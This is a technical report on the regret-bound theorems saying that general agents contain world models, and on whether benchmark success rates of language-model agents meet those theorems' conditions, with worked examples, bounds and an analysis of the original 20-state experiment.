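# Whether the measured task success of language-model agents meets the regret bounds of world-model theorems

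## The question and the terms it needs

A world model is an estimate of how an environment will change in response to each action an agent might take. Some AI systems contain one by design, as a component that predicts the next state before the system acts. Most language-model agents have no such component. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and feeds the results back. Researchers disagree about whether the language model still learns a world model in training, and the textbook sets out evidence for and against.

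Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that comes close enough to the best possible success on a wide enough set of multi-step goals must have a predictive model of its environment. This result seems to support a short argument: capable agents must have world models, language-model agents are capable, and therefore language-model agents have world models.

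In the theorem, "capable" means that an agent meets a numerical condition on how often it succeeds and at what, but in the second premise it usually means that the agent gives a general impression of ability or scores well on some benchmark. Whether benchmark scores satisfy the theorem's condition is an empirical question about success rates, so it can't be answered by a proof.

### Who draws the inference

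The question arises because the lay summary of *General agents need world models*, written for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, states the theorem's result for "any AI agent that can solve multi-step goal-directed tasks" and concludes that there is "no capability without understanding". The summary links a better model to a higher probability of success but does not specify how high that probability has to be, or on how many goals. The poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues, which has the same title, shortens the result to "Agents = World models".

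In June 2025, the blog post *No World Model, No General AI* (Suwandi, 2025) applied the theorem to language models. It presented the theorem as proof of a 2023 remark by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that networks trained to predict the next word learn a world model. But the theorem concerns agents that succeed at goals, while Sutskever was describing what networks learn from predicting text, and Suwandi gave no success rates to connect the two. Zhu (2026) is more careful in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, cautioning that a model that predicts plausible sequences may still be wrong about the consequences of actions, particularly in unfamiliar situations or over long stretches.

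Developers of language-model agents cite the theorem as a reason for their work. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, wrote that it establishes world models as "necessary for general-purpose agents", and then trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, web page or phone screen will show next. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, cite it in their opening paragraph and apply it to language-model agents with long tasks. Yet both groups think present agents lack adequate world models. The Qwen Team calls world modelling a missing piece, and Sun and colleagues found agents that took unsupported assumptions for facts and kept to plans that feedback had already contradicted. The theorem implies that agents with this deficiency cannot meet its success condition, so whether it can be used to show that present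 agents have accurate world models depends on how well they perform.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, asked whether large models can count as partial world models, accurate only for the states and actions relevant to what a user wants. They proved that agents that achieve users' intents across tasks must have such partial models. This conclusion, too, holds only for agents that achieve those intents.

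The most permissive wording comes from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field. Levine writes that the error of the extracted model shrinks as goals chain more sub-goals together, "even for agents that usually fail". The phrase is accurate, because the 2025 bound allows success far below the best possible, but taken alone it would cover nearly every agent. The theorem also requires the agent to reach a given fraction of the best possible success rate on every goal in the set, and the smaller the fraction, the longer the chains must be. An agent that succeeds one time in twenty on every long goal can therefore qualify, while one that succeeds nineteen times in twenty on most goals but never on a few does not.

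If an agent's success is too low to meet the condition, the theorems do not imply that it has a world model, but it may still have one. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn a world model and still fall short because it plans badly.

### States, actions and goals

When an agent shops on the web for its user, the shop is at any moment in some *state*, which includes the page that is open, whether the user is logged in, and what is in the basket. An *action* is anything the agent can do next, such as clicking or typing a line of text. The *transition probability*, p, is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If clicking "Pay" brings up the order confirmation nine times in ten, p for the confirmation page is 0.9. In the theorems, a *world model* is a set of estimates of these probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and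 next state, with a limit on how far off each estimate can be.

Some other researchers use the term more loosely, for a representation inside a network of the current state alone, such as the position on a game board. Richens and colleagues exclude that usage because they want a model that an agent could plan with. However, they require little for an agent to have one. The agent's choices must determine the estimates, so that someone who could give it enough goals could work them out, but the agent need not plan with them.

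A *goal-conditioned policy* is a rule that takes a goal and the history and returns the next action. For the shopping agent, the goal is the user's request, and the policy is the language model together with its harness. The same model in a different harness may behave differently, in which case it counts as a different agent.

Goals consist of *sub-goals*. Each specifies states to reach or actions to take, and when: now, at the next step, or eventually. "Log in, then put a blue kettle in the basket, then reach the confirmation page" has three sub-goals in a fixed order, so its *goal depth*, n, is 3. The depth is still 3 if the agent needs forty clicks, because "eventually" allows any number of actions in between.

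A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed sequence of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot succeeds if it does either. The goal's depth is the depth of its longer branch, so "order the kettle as above, or tell the user that it is out of stock" has depth 3.

### From success rate to regret

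Suppose the shopping agent completes the kettle order in 60% of runs. How good that is depends on what was possible. If the shop's payment service is so unreliable that even the best conceivable agent would get the order through only 80% of the time, the shopping agent has achieved three quarters of what it could have. *Regret*, δ, is the missing quarter. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, writes it as

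δ = 1 − V / V*

where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability that any policy could reach. Here δ = 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. The *failure rate*, the plain share of runs that fail, is 0.40. Readers who turn to the original papers should know that Richens and colleagues call δ itself a "failure rate", although they define it relative to the best possible agent.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a small example in which all the regret comes from one wrong choice. Five positions lie in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. It must reach either end and then jump back to the middle with one more move in the same direction. A move sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. The agent can retry failed moves on the way to the end, but the final jump must work the first time.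 An agent that always goes left therefore succeeds with the probability that a left move works, and one that always goes right succeeds with the probability that a right move works. If these probabilities are 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right, the agent that goes left has a regret of 0.25.

The same failure rate can go with very different regrets:

| Success rate | Best possible | Failure rate | Regret |
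|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Since V* cannot exceed 1, dividing by it never makes V smaller, and the regret on a task is never larger than the failure rate. The two are equal if perfect success is possible, or if the agent never succeeds at a task that some policy could sometimes complete, in which case both are 1. A published failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the regret for that task, even where nobody knows V*, and a low failure rate guarantees low regret. A high failure rate may not show whether the regret is high or low, as in the last row of the table.

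V* is the maximum over all policies, including any that happens to contain the right answer from the start. This largely settles its value for many tasks. If a task has a fixed solution and a predictable environment, V* is 1, however hard the solution is to find, and every failure counts in full toward regret. Chance in the environment, like the unreliable payment service, brings V* below 1. If a task is impossible, V* is 0 and the formula is undefined, and Nayebi leaves such goals out.

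### Worst case and average

An agent has a regret for each goal, and the theorems differ in how they combine them. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret on any goal in a set. *Average regret* is the mean over the set. For a shopping agent with three tasks they might come out like this:

| Task | Success rate | Best possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a parcel | 90% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Order a kettle | 60% | 80% | 0.25 |
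| Return a faulty item | 0% | 50% | 1.00 |

The average regret is 0.45 and the worst-case regret is 1. One has to calculate the regret for each task before averaging. Calculating it once from the mean success rate (50%) and the mean of the best possible rates (about 77%) would give 0.35, which is too low.

The mean failure rate, 0.50, is still an upper limit on the average regret, but it puts no useful limit on the worst case. On a suite of a hundred tasks, an agent that is perfect at ninety-nine and always fails the last has an average regret of 0.01 and a worst-case regret of 1. Richens and colleagues assume a worst-case limit, so their theorem guarantees nothing about an agent that always fails at even one goal, which was the case for the agent they trained to test it. Nayebi assumes only low average regret over a stated set of goals and obtains a model that is accurate on average.

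Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a good reason not to rely on the worst case in *World Models in Pieces*: a few badly understood transitions can dominate a worst-case figure even if the agent hardly ever needs them. Success on the web often depends on a single step, such as logging in, choosing the right variant of an item or submitting the checkout form. An agent that understands these steps can do well even if it is quite wrong about the rest of the site. Its worst-case regret over all possible goals would be high, and would not show which parts of the site it understands.

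### Level, depth and coverage

Comparing a measured result with any of these theorems requires three facts: the agent's level of success, the goal depth at which it reached that level, and the coverage, meaning how much of the required set of goals the tasks represent. The level of success must be expressed as a regret, or as a failure rate that is an upper bound on the regret. If a theorem has a worst-case condition, the comparison requires one of these values for every goal.

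Benchmark reports seldom give a goal depth, and more often give the number of actions or the time the work would take a person. Levine, in the same chapter as the theorem, reports *time horizons*, which measure how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes about half the time. These times can't be converted into depth, because a person may spend a whole day on one sub-goal, such as finding the cause of a fault, or meet twenty in a minute by filling in a form in the prescribed order. To get a depth, someone has to go through the task and count the sub-goals that had to be met in sequence.

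The 2025 theorem, as stated, covers every goal up to depth n that can be built from the environment's states and actions. Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n. The proof uses far fewer goals, called *probe goals*, which are either-or goals designed so that the agent's first action reveals its estimate of a transition probability.

A probe goal for the shopping agent could offer two ways to succeed. The agent can press A and then reach the confirmation page at most seven times in ten payment attempts, or press B and reach it more than seven times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9, the B branch has a 93% chance of success and the A branch 7%, so pressing A gives a regret of 0.92. If p is 0.5, the A branch has about a 95% chance. An agent with low regret must press B in the first case and A in the second, so its choice shows whether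 it estimates p to be above or below roughly 0.74. Under Cifuentes's counting method, this goal has a depth of 21, with one step for the first press and two for each of the ten payments (the attempt and its outcome).

Customers would not ask an agent to pursue a probe goal. Ordinary shopping tasks measure whether the requested item arrives, so an agent can excel at them while its regret on probe goals remains unknown.

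## The 2025 theorem and the agent its authors tested

Richens and colleagues proved two theorems. The first limits the error in an agent's implied estimates of transition probabilities, based on the agent's worst-case regret and the depth of the goals it can handle. The second shows that no such limit exists for agents whose goals concern only the next step. They then trained agents in a small artificial environment and recovered a model from the agents' choices, although these agents did not meet the first theorem's condition.

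### Assumptions and guarantee

The first theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The environment is stationary, meaning its transition probabilities do not change over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state. Its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action. Its regret is at most δ on every goal up to depth n.

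Ordinary computer work fits these assumptions poorly. A web shop changes its prices and stock, and an agent sees only the page, not the shop's database. No sequence of clicks brings back a deleted account. Language models usually choose their output partly at random. Cifuentes has since extended the theorem to agents that act at random and see only part of the state, but he kept the requirement that every state be reachable from every other.

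Under the 2025 assumptions, the agent's policy determines an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The permitted error shrinks as goals get deeper or regret falls. It is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict. The error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of depth, so halving it takes about four times the depth.

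For rare events, the permitted error is small in absolute terms but large compared with p. Suppose one payment in a hundred charges the customer twice. With n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the permitted error is 0.02, which is twice p, so an agent could treat double charging as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that for any finite depth there can be unlikely transitions that the agent does not have to learn.

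### How the proof reads probabilities off choices

In the proof, an observer works out p from the agent's first actions on a series of probe goals. In the shop example, the agent can meet each goal either by pressing A and then reaching the confirmation page at most k times in m payment attempts, or by pressing B and then reaching it more than k times. The observer raises k from 0 to m and notes which button the agent presses each time.

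The best possible chance of success on each branch depends only on p. The agent has to return to the payment page between attempts, but the goal sets no time limit and every state can be reached from every other, so a suitable policy returns with probability 1. The number of confirmations in m attempts therefore follows a binomial distribution.

Richens and colleagues also had to show that no other policy does better. They imagined adding an action that returns the agent directly to the payment page. An extra action cannot lower the best possible probability of success, and even with this one the agent cannot influence whether a payment goes through. The binomial probabilities are therefore the highest any policy can reach.

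With p = 0.9 and ten attempts, the two branches compare as follows:

| k | Chance of at most k confirmations (press A) | Chance of more than k (press B) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect agent presses B when k is 8 or less and A when k is 9 or more. It switches at the median of the distribution, the value with at least half the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives 9/10, the correct estimate. The median of a binomial distribution is always within 1 of its mean, mp, so the estimate from a perfect agent is off by at most 1/m.

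An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong value of k, but a limit on its regret also limits how far off the switch can be. If the agent presses A at k = 8, its regret is 1 − 0.26/0.74, or about 0.64. If it presses B at k = 9, its regret is about 0.46. An agent whose regret never exceeds 0.5 can make only the mistake at k = 9, so the observer will estimate 0.9 or 1.0. With a limit of 0.9, the agent could also switch at k = 8, and the observer would then estimate 0.8.

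To make this general, let k* be the smallest k at which the agent presses A, and let X be the number of successes in m attempts. The agent pressed A at k* and B at k* − 1, both times with regret of at most δ. It follows that

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)  and  P(X ≥ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

The right-hand side is one half when δ = 0, one third when δ = 0.5, and about 0.09 when δ = 0.9. When δ = 0, k* is the median. In every case k* must leave a minimum probability on either side, which keeps it out of the far tails of the distribution.

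The last step turns this into a distance. According to the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, any random quantity has a chance of at most 1/(1 + t²) of lying t or more standard deviations above its mean, and the same holds below the mean. If k* is t standard deviations from the mean, then 1/(1 + t²) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which simplifies to t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). The standard deviation of X is √(mp(1 − p)). Multiplying it by the largest possible t, and dividing by m to get from a number of successes to a probability, gives

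|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − δ)) )

A probe goal with m attempts has depth n = 2m + 1. Replacing m with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's formula, and both the factor of 2 and the n − 1 come from this substitution.

### The depth required

Solving the formula for n gives the depth at which the theorem guarantees a chosen accuracy. For a transition with p = 0.5:

| Largest regret δ | Depth for an error of at most 0.1 | Depth for an error of at most 0.05 |
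|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52 | 204 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 251 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 401 |
| 0.9 | 501 | 2,001 |

For a transition with probability 0.5, an error of 0.1 means that the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The theorem requires goals with about fifty sub-goals in a fixed order to guarantee even this rough estimate for a near-perfect agent, with a regret of 0.01. Raising the regret to 0.5 only doubles the required depth. More predictable transitions require less depth, so at p = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, a depth of 37 guarantees an error of at most 0.1.

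These depths are sufficient but usually not necessary. The Chebyshev inequality holds for every distribution, so it is loose when the distribution is known to be binomial. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, summing the binomial probabilities exactly shows that ten attempts, a depth of 21, keep the error to 0.1, whereas the table lists a depth of 101. For δ = 0.9, a depth of 101 is enough instead of 501. Richens and colleagues also derive a sharper approximation for small δ and large n, in which the error shrinks in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. In simulations by Lu and colleagues at n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the 2025 bound was about 0.053 above the mean error on transitions for which the agent's choices had passed a check against that regret limit. An agent that falls short of the table's depths by a factor of two or three may therefore still have estimates as accurate as those in the table.

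In practice, regret tends to rise with goal depth, which makes it harder for a weak agent to make up for high regret with very deep goals than the formula suggests. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent acts on the current state alone and is less than perfect at some goal, its regret will exceed any limit below 1 once goals are deep enough. Their proof repeats the same goal many times, with a return to the start in between. An agent that reaches 99% of the best possible success once will reach less than half of it after 69 repetitions. This calculation assumes that the agent handles each repetition as well as it handles the goal alone, which a goal-conditioned policy need not do.

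If an agent loses a constant share of its success with each sub-goal, greater depth improves the guarantee only up to a point. If it keeps 99% per sub-goal, 1 − δ is 0.99 to the power n, and the product (n − 1)(1 − δ) in the formula peaks at a depth of about 100. At p = 0.5, the error bound is 0.12 at that depth and 0.39 at a depth of 500. For an agent that keeps 99.9% per sub-goal, the lowest bound is 0.04, at a depth of about 1,000. For one that keeps 90%, the bound never falls below 0.40, which is hardly better than knowing nothing.

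### The goals that the proof uses

The proof needs about m probe goals for each transition, one for each value of k. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, so with m = 50 attempts per goal, the proof needs about 100,000 goals in total. Richens and colleagues note that an observer can find the switching point by binary search, which takes about six queries per transition rather than fifty.

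Each probe goal is easy to state in words but enormous when written out as a logical formula. "At most seven in ten" allows 968 sequences of successes and failures, and the two branches together have 1,024. With 50 attempts, the total is about 10¹⁵. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language would not need the full formula, but it would have to understand that its first action commits it to one branch.

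Richens and colleagues expect many other sets of tasks to be sufficient too, and leave finding them to future work. Until someone finds a sufficient set that resembles ordinary tasks, a high benchmark score does not by itself meet the theorem's condition.

### Transitions with certain outcomes

If p is 0 or 1, then p(1 − p) is 0, so the permitted error is also 0 for every δ below 1.

Suppose a command to rename a file always works. The agent can meet a probe goal with one attempt, and so a depth of 3, either by pressing A and then seeing the command fail or by pressing B and then seeing it work. If the agent presses A, it cannot succeed, and its regret is 1. Any regret limit below 1 therefore forces it to press B, and the observer's estimate is then exactly 1.

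In an environment where every outcome is certain, a deterministic agent either always or never achieves a given goal. Its regret on each achievable goal is therefore 0 or 1, so a limit of 0.9 and a limit of 0.01 both require it to succeed at every achievable goal in the set. The table of depths does not apply to such an environment. Instead, the agent has to get the short probe goals right for every transition. This matters for language-model agents because much of their work is editing files, running programs and similar operations whose results are often fully predictable.

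The observer has to know in advance that outcomes are certain. Otherwise, an agent's bet on failure in a single attempt shows only that p is at most 1/(2 − δ), or two thirds if δ is 0.5. The observer again needs many attempts to establish that an event is rare or impossible. If an agent with δ = 0.5 prefers "never in 50 attempts" to "at least once", p is at most about 0.02.

### Goals that concern only the next step

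At n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no guarantee, and Theorem 2 shows that no better proof could provide one. The theorem concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals all have the form "be in one of these states immediately after the next action". Richens and colleagues showed that even an agent that is optimal for every such goal reveals nothing about the value of any transition probability.

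For each state and each set of target states, a myopic agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target. If all actions in an environment have the same effect, every choice is optimal, and the probability of any one transition could be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot rule out that the agent is in such an environment. The observer may learn that one action is at least as good as another, but not how likely either is to work.

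A probe goal avoids this by making the agent weigh an event against its opposite, so the right choice depends on the size of p.

A test in which every task ends after one action, such as choosing the right button on a single screen, therefore cannot meet the condition, even if the agent gets a perfect score. The agent may well know how likely each button is to work, but Theorem 2 implies that the score does not prove this.

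### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested how well their method works on agents that exceed the regret bound. They randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents took random actions in it for 500 to 10,000 steps and learned a model of it from what they observed. Given any goal, each agent then computed the best policy according to its model. The researchers trained ten agents at each of eleven training lengths.

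The recovery algorithm had no access to these models and used only the agents' choices on goals with maximum depths from 10 to 600. It was simpler than the procedure in the proof and had weaker guarantees. The agents chose between a run of successes and a run of failures, for example 100 successful transitions in a row or 90 failed ones, rather than between "at most k" and "more than k".

For every training length and every depth, the agents had a regret of 1 on some goals. On the poster for *General agents need world models*, the researchers wrote that this "strongly violates" the assumed bound.

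When goals consist of long runs, a small error in the agent's estimate can produce extreme regret. If p is 0.5 but the agent believes it is 0.52, the agent will prefer 100 successes in a row to 90 failures in a row, because 0.52¹⁰⁰ is greater than 0.48⁹⁰. The run of 90 failures is actually 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times more likely, so the agent's regret is 0.999. Both runs are so improbable that no one could measure this regret by letting the agent try. Richens and colleagues could calculate it because they knew the true transition probabilities.

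They therefore looked at averages. For each agent they determined the greatest depth at which its mean regret was no more than 0.04, and found that the mean error of the recovered model fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth. The theorem's worst-case bound has the same form. A selection of the mean errors:

| Training steps | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 50 | Error at depth 600 | Error expected from counting |
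|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

The last column was calculated for this report as a comparison. It gives the typical error from estimating a probability of 0.2 by trying each action in each state equally often and counting the outcomes.

Within each row, deeper goals reduce the error at first and then make almost no difference. They hardly help the agents with 500 training steps. The decline with the square root of depth appears only across agents with different amounts of training, because better-trained agents keep their regret low at greater depths. Simply counting observations would produce a similar pattern, because sampling error falls with the square root of their number. With twenty times as much training, sampling error should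 fall by a factor of about 4.5, and the error at depth 600 fell by a factor of 5.

These errors can be compared with the error from guessing that every transition probability is zero. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so their mean is 1/20, and guessing zero would give a mean error of exactly 0.05. Richens and colleagues describe their mean as covering every possible state, action and outcome. Taken literally, only 55 of their 110 combinations of training length and depth did better than guessing zero, and none of those with 3,000 training steps or fewer did. The best result, 0.031, would be about 40% lower than the error from guessing zero.

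However, the figures fit better if the mean covers only possible transitions. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If each has five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities by counting gives a typical error of 0.032 per outcome, almost exactly the reported figure. The agent would correctly estimate a probability of zero for the other 15 next states, which never occur, so its error averaged over all 20 would be only about 0.008. If the mean does leave out impossible transitions, guessing zero for every probability would give an error of at least 0.2, and every result in the experiment is well below that.

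### What the experiment shows about agents that break the condition

On the second reading, the algorithm recovered almost everything the agents had learned. This is impressive for a method that uses only first actions, but the way the agents were built largely explains it. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof still works if regret is measured against the agent's own model instead of the real environment. The procedure then recovers the agent's model, whether or not that model is correct. The agents in the experiment chose whatever was best according to their own models, so they had no regret by this measure, even on goals where their real regret was 1.

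The altered condition assumes that the agent has a model, so it cannot be used to prove that the agent has one. The experiment has the same limitation, since it shows only that breaking the regret limit does not prevent recovery when an agent has a model and plans well with it. It did not include an agent that breaks the limit for other reasons, such as losing track of a long goal, giving up early or misunderstanding the choice between branches. The first actions of such an agent might have little to do with p, but the procedure would still produce a number for every transition, with no sign that it was meaningless. Language-model agents can fail in all these ways, so the low errors in this environment are weak evidence about them.

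The mean error can also be low when the errors on some transitions are large. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test, also with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents that planned with models learned from 4,000 random steps. They checked whether each agent's choices about a transition were compatible with a given regret limit. Between 3% and 54% of the sampled transitions passed, depending on the limit and the depth of the goals. Few passed under a strict limit, even though the agents planned with a model, and the share was lowest when the strictest limit was combined with the deepest goals. Across all sampled transitions, the mean error stayed high at every depth, and many of the estimates were badly wrong.

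### What the theorem leaves open

An agent with low regret on the probe goals must have accurate estimates, so an agent with a badly wrong estimate must have high regret on at least one of those goals. But an agent with high regret can still have accurate estimates, like the agent that believed 0.52 instead of 0.5. Some agents have a good model but miss the bound because they plan badly. Richens and colleagues' method isn't guaranteed to find the model in these agents, but they suggest that *probing*, which looks for information in a network's internal activity, could find it.

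"Contain" in the paper's title also has a limited meaning. It means that the information needed to simulate the environment is present in the policy, whether or not the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. A hypothetical agent that looked up every first move in a huge table would qualify if its regret were low enough, because an observer could work out the transition probabilities from the table. A neural network's internal activity determines its policy, so the information must also be present in that activity, but the theorem does not establish where or in what form.

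This is still more than similar older results provide. The statistician Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences are consistent enough, we can describe it as acting on beliefs and values. Those beliefs may be false, and Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their own theorem measures regret against the real environment, so the estimates it guarantees must be close to the real probabilities.

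## Theorems for agents that act at random or succeed only on average

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent is deterministic, sees the full state and stays within its regret limit on every goal. A typical language-model agent meets none of these conditions. As Levine explains, a language model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). The software around it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same request can lead to different first actions. A developer can make the agent nearly deterministic by always picking the most probable token, but that creates a different policy, whose success rate would have to be measured separately.

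Language-model agents also work with hidden state. *Agent-BRACE* (2026), which trains a language model to track its uncertainty, treats long tasks as partially observed because the latest observation does not determine the state. An optimal agent must then act on the whole history or on a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given that history. For example, a checkout page may look the same whether or not the payment service is working, but an agent that has just seen two payments fail has reason to think the service is down.

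Benchmarks usually report only average success. Cifuentes's extension to random choices and hidden state still requires a limit on regret for every goal, and the limit must be lower than the one in the 2025 theorem. Nayebi's theorem requires only that average regret be low.

### Agents that choose at random

When an agent acts at random, it presses A on a probe goal with some probability and B with the rest. The observer in Cifuentes's proof raises k from 0 to m as before, but now records which button the agent is more likely to press, and estimates p from the point at which the preference changes from B to A. With m attempts, and so a goal depth of 2m + 1, the estimate satisfies

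|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m,  where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

The logarithm is the natural one, and δ must be below 1/2.

L reflects how tightly the regret bound constrains the agent's preference. Suppose the better branch of a probe goal succeeds with probability F and the other with probability 1 − F. An agent that presses the wrong button at least half the time succeeds with probability at most 1/2. If its regret is at most δ, it also succeeds with probability at least (1 − δ)F, so F is at most 1/(2(1 − δ)). When F is higher than that, an agent with regret at most δ must press the right button more than half the time.

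With δ = 0.2, this value is 62.5%. In the shop with p = 0.9 and ten attempts, B has a 74% chance at k = 8 and A has a 65% chance at k = 9. Both chances are above 62.5%, so the agent must favour B at k = 8 and A at k = 9, and its preference changes where a perfect agent's would. With δ = 0.4, the value rises to 83%. The agent may then favour the wrong button at k = 8 or k = 9, but not at k = 7, where B has a 93% chance.

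The preference of an agent that acts at random can therefore be wrong only where the worse branch has a chance of at least (1 − 2δ)/(2(1 − δ)). L is the logarithm of the reciprocal of this minimum. The minimum reaches zero at δ = 1/2, whereas the minimum for a deterministic agent, (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), stays above zero for every δ below 1.

The table below gives the guarantees for 100 attempts, a depth of 201, and p = 0.5. Its last column uses the exact binomial probabilities instead of Cifuentes's general inequality.

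| Largest regret δ | Deterministic agent, 2025 bound | Random choices, Cifuentes's bound | Random choices, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | none | none |

Acting at random loosens the error bound only slightly while regret is low, but much more when an agent's success declines as goals get deeper. If an agent that acts at random keeps 99% of the best possible success with each sub-goal, its regret passes 1/2 at a depth of 69, and Cifuentes's theorem guarantees nothing beyond that depth. At p = 0.5, its lowest error bound is about 0.28, at a depth of about 50. A deterministic agent with the same losses reaches 0.12 at a depth of about 100. An agent that keeps 99.9% per sub-goal reaches about 0.07 if it acts at random and 0.04 if it is deterministic.

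The observer also needs to know how likely the agent is to press each button. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the probability of pressing A is a sum over all the texts the model might write first. The observer can't simply read that sum off the model's output, although Levine's description of language models might suggest otherwise, and in practice has to run the agent repeatedly from the same starting point. If δ is 0.2 and one branch is certain to succeed, the agent presses the right button at least 80% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs has a 99% chance of being correct. If δ is 0.49, the agent may press the right button only 51% of the time, and the observer needs nearly 7,000 runs for a 95% chance of a correct majority.

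### Why the limit is one half

An agent can reach a regret of 1/2 on every probe goal without its choices revealing anything about p. Suppose it flips a fair coin to decide between A and B, and then carries out the chosen branch perfectly. Its probability of success is

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½

The best possible probability is F, so the regret is 1 − 1/(2F). Since F lies between 1/2 and 1, the regret lies between 0 and 1/2. It reaches 1/2 only if one branch is certain to succeed, as branch A is when k = m. But the agent presses each button half the time for every k and p, so an observer cannot learn p from its choices.

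Cifuentes shows that an agent can carry out a branch perfectly by moving at random, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that clicks at random will sooner or later return to the payment page and press "Pay" ten times, and no policy can improve the odds of those payments. So an agent that knows only which two buttons in the shop stand for the two branches can keep its regret on every probe goal to 1/2 or less.

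A deterministic agent has no such option and must press one of the buttons. If it picks the wrong one when the other branch is nearly certain to succeed, its regret is close to 1. This is why the 2025 theorem can allow any regret below 1. Levine's phrase "even for agents that usually fail" fits deterministic agents, but an agent that acts at random must achieve more than half of what is possible on every goal. Levine's time horizon, which uses a success rate of about one half, is a borderline case because success in half of all runs is a regret of exactly 1/2 on a task that some policy can always complete.

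Cifuentes attributes the limit to the two-way choices in the proof. If a goal offered four ranges for the number of confirmations instead of two, an agent that picked a range at random could have a regret of up to 3/4. A theorem that used such goals might therefore have a higher limit, but Cifuentes does not prove one.

### Fewer goals, with tiny chances of success

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals on which the agent has to do well. Each probe goal covers only two sequences of outcomes instead of hundreds: r successes in a row after pressing A, or s failures in a row after pressing B. Richens and colleagues used such goals in their experiment. For a deterministic agent, Cifuentes proved that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of 1/√m. The agent must be optimal on all two-sequence goals up to depth 2m + 1, or have a regret below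 1/2 on all of them up to depth 6m + 1. The proof itself uses a number of goals that grows only in proportion to m.

Suppose p is 0.3 and an agent must choose between r successes in a row and 100 failures in a row. A perfect agent prefers the successes up to r = 29 and the failures from r = 30, because 0.3²⁹ is greater than 0.7¹⁰⁰ and 0.3³⁰ is smaller. It would switch at r = 30 only if p were between about 0.297 and 0.302. Even a deterministic agent with a regret of 0.49 could delay the switch by only one step, because each additional success makes the run of successes 3.3 times less likely.

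However, both branches have a chance of success below 10⁻¹⁵, so nobody could measure the agent's regret by having it attempt the goal. The 2025 experiment had the same problem. Ordinary probe goals don't, because their better branch always has at least a one-half chance of success.

### Goals about a hidden state

Cifuentes's bound for random policies holds unchanged if the agent receives only observations, however uninformative they are. Even an agent that sees only a blank screen can perform as well as any other after the first press, because moving at random doesn't require seeing anything. Only the choice between A and B depends on knowledge of p. The agent couldn't have learned p from its own observations, but if it meets the regret limit, its choices must still reflect p.

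Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and notes that it depends heavily on how the goals are defined. The goals concern the hidden state, so the agent may achieve one without noticing. A benchmark that checks a shop's database after each run has goals of this kind. If goals instead concern only what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may not need the true transition probabilities. If the agent sees only a blank screen, for example, no such goal depends on them.

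The theorem also assumes no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that it might become false if the agent had to trade success against speed. Real agents always face some limit on time, steps or money, and they would reach it long before random clicking produced a hundred payment attempts.

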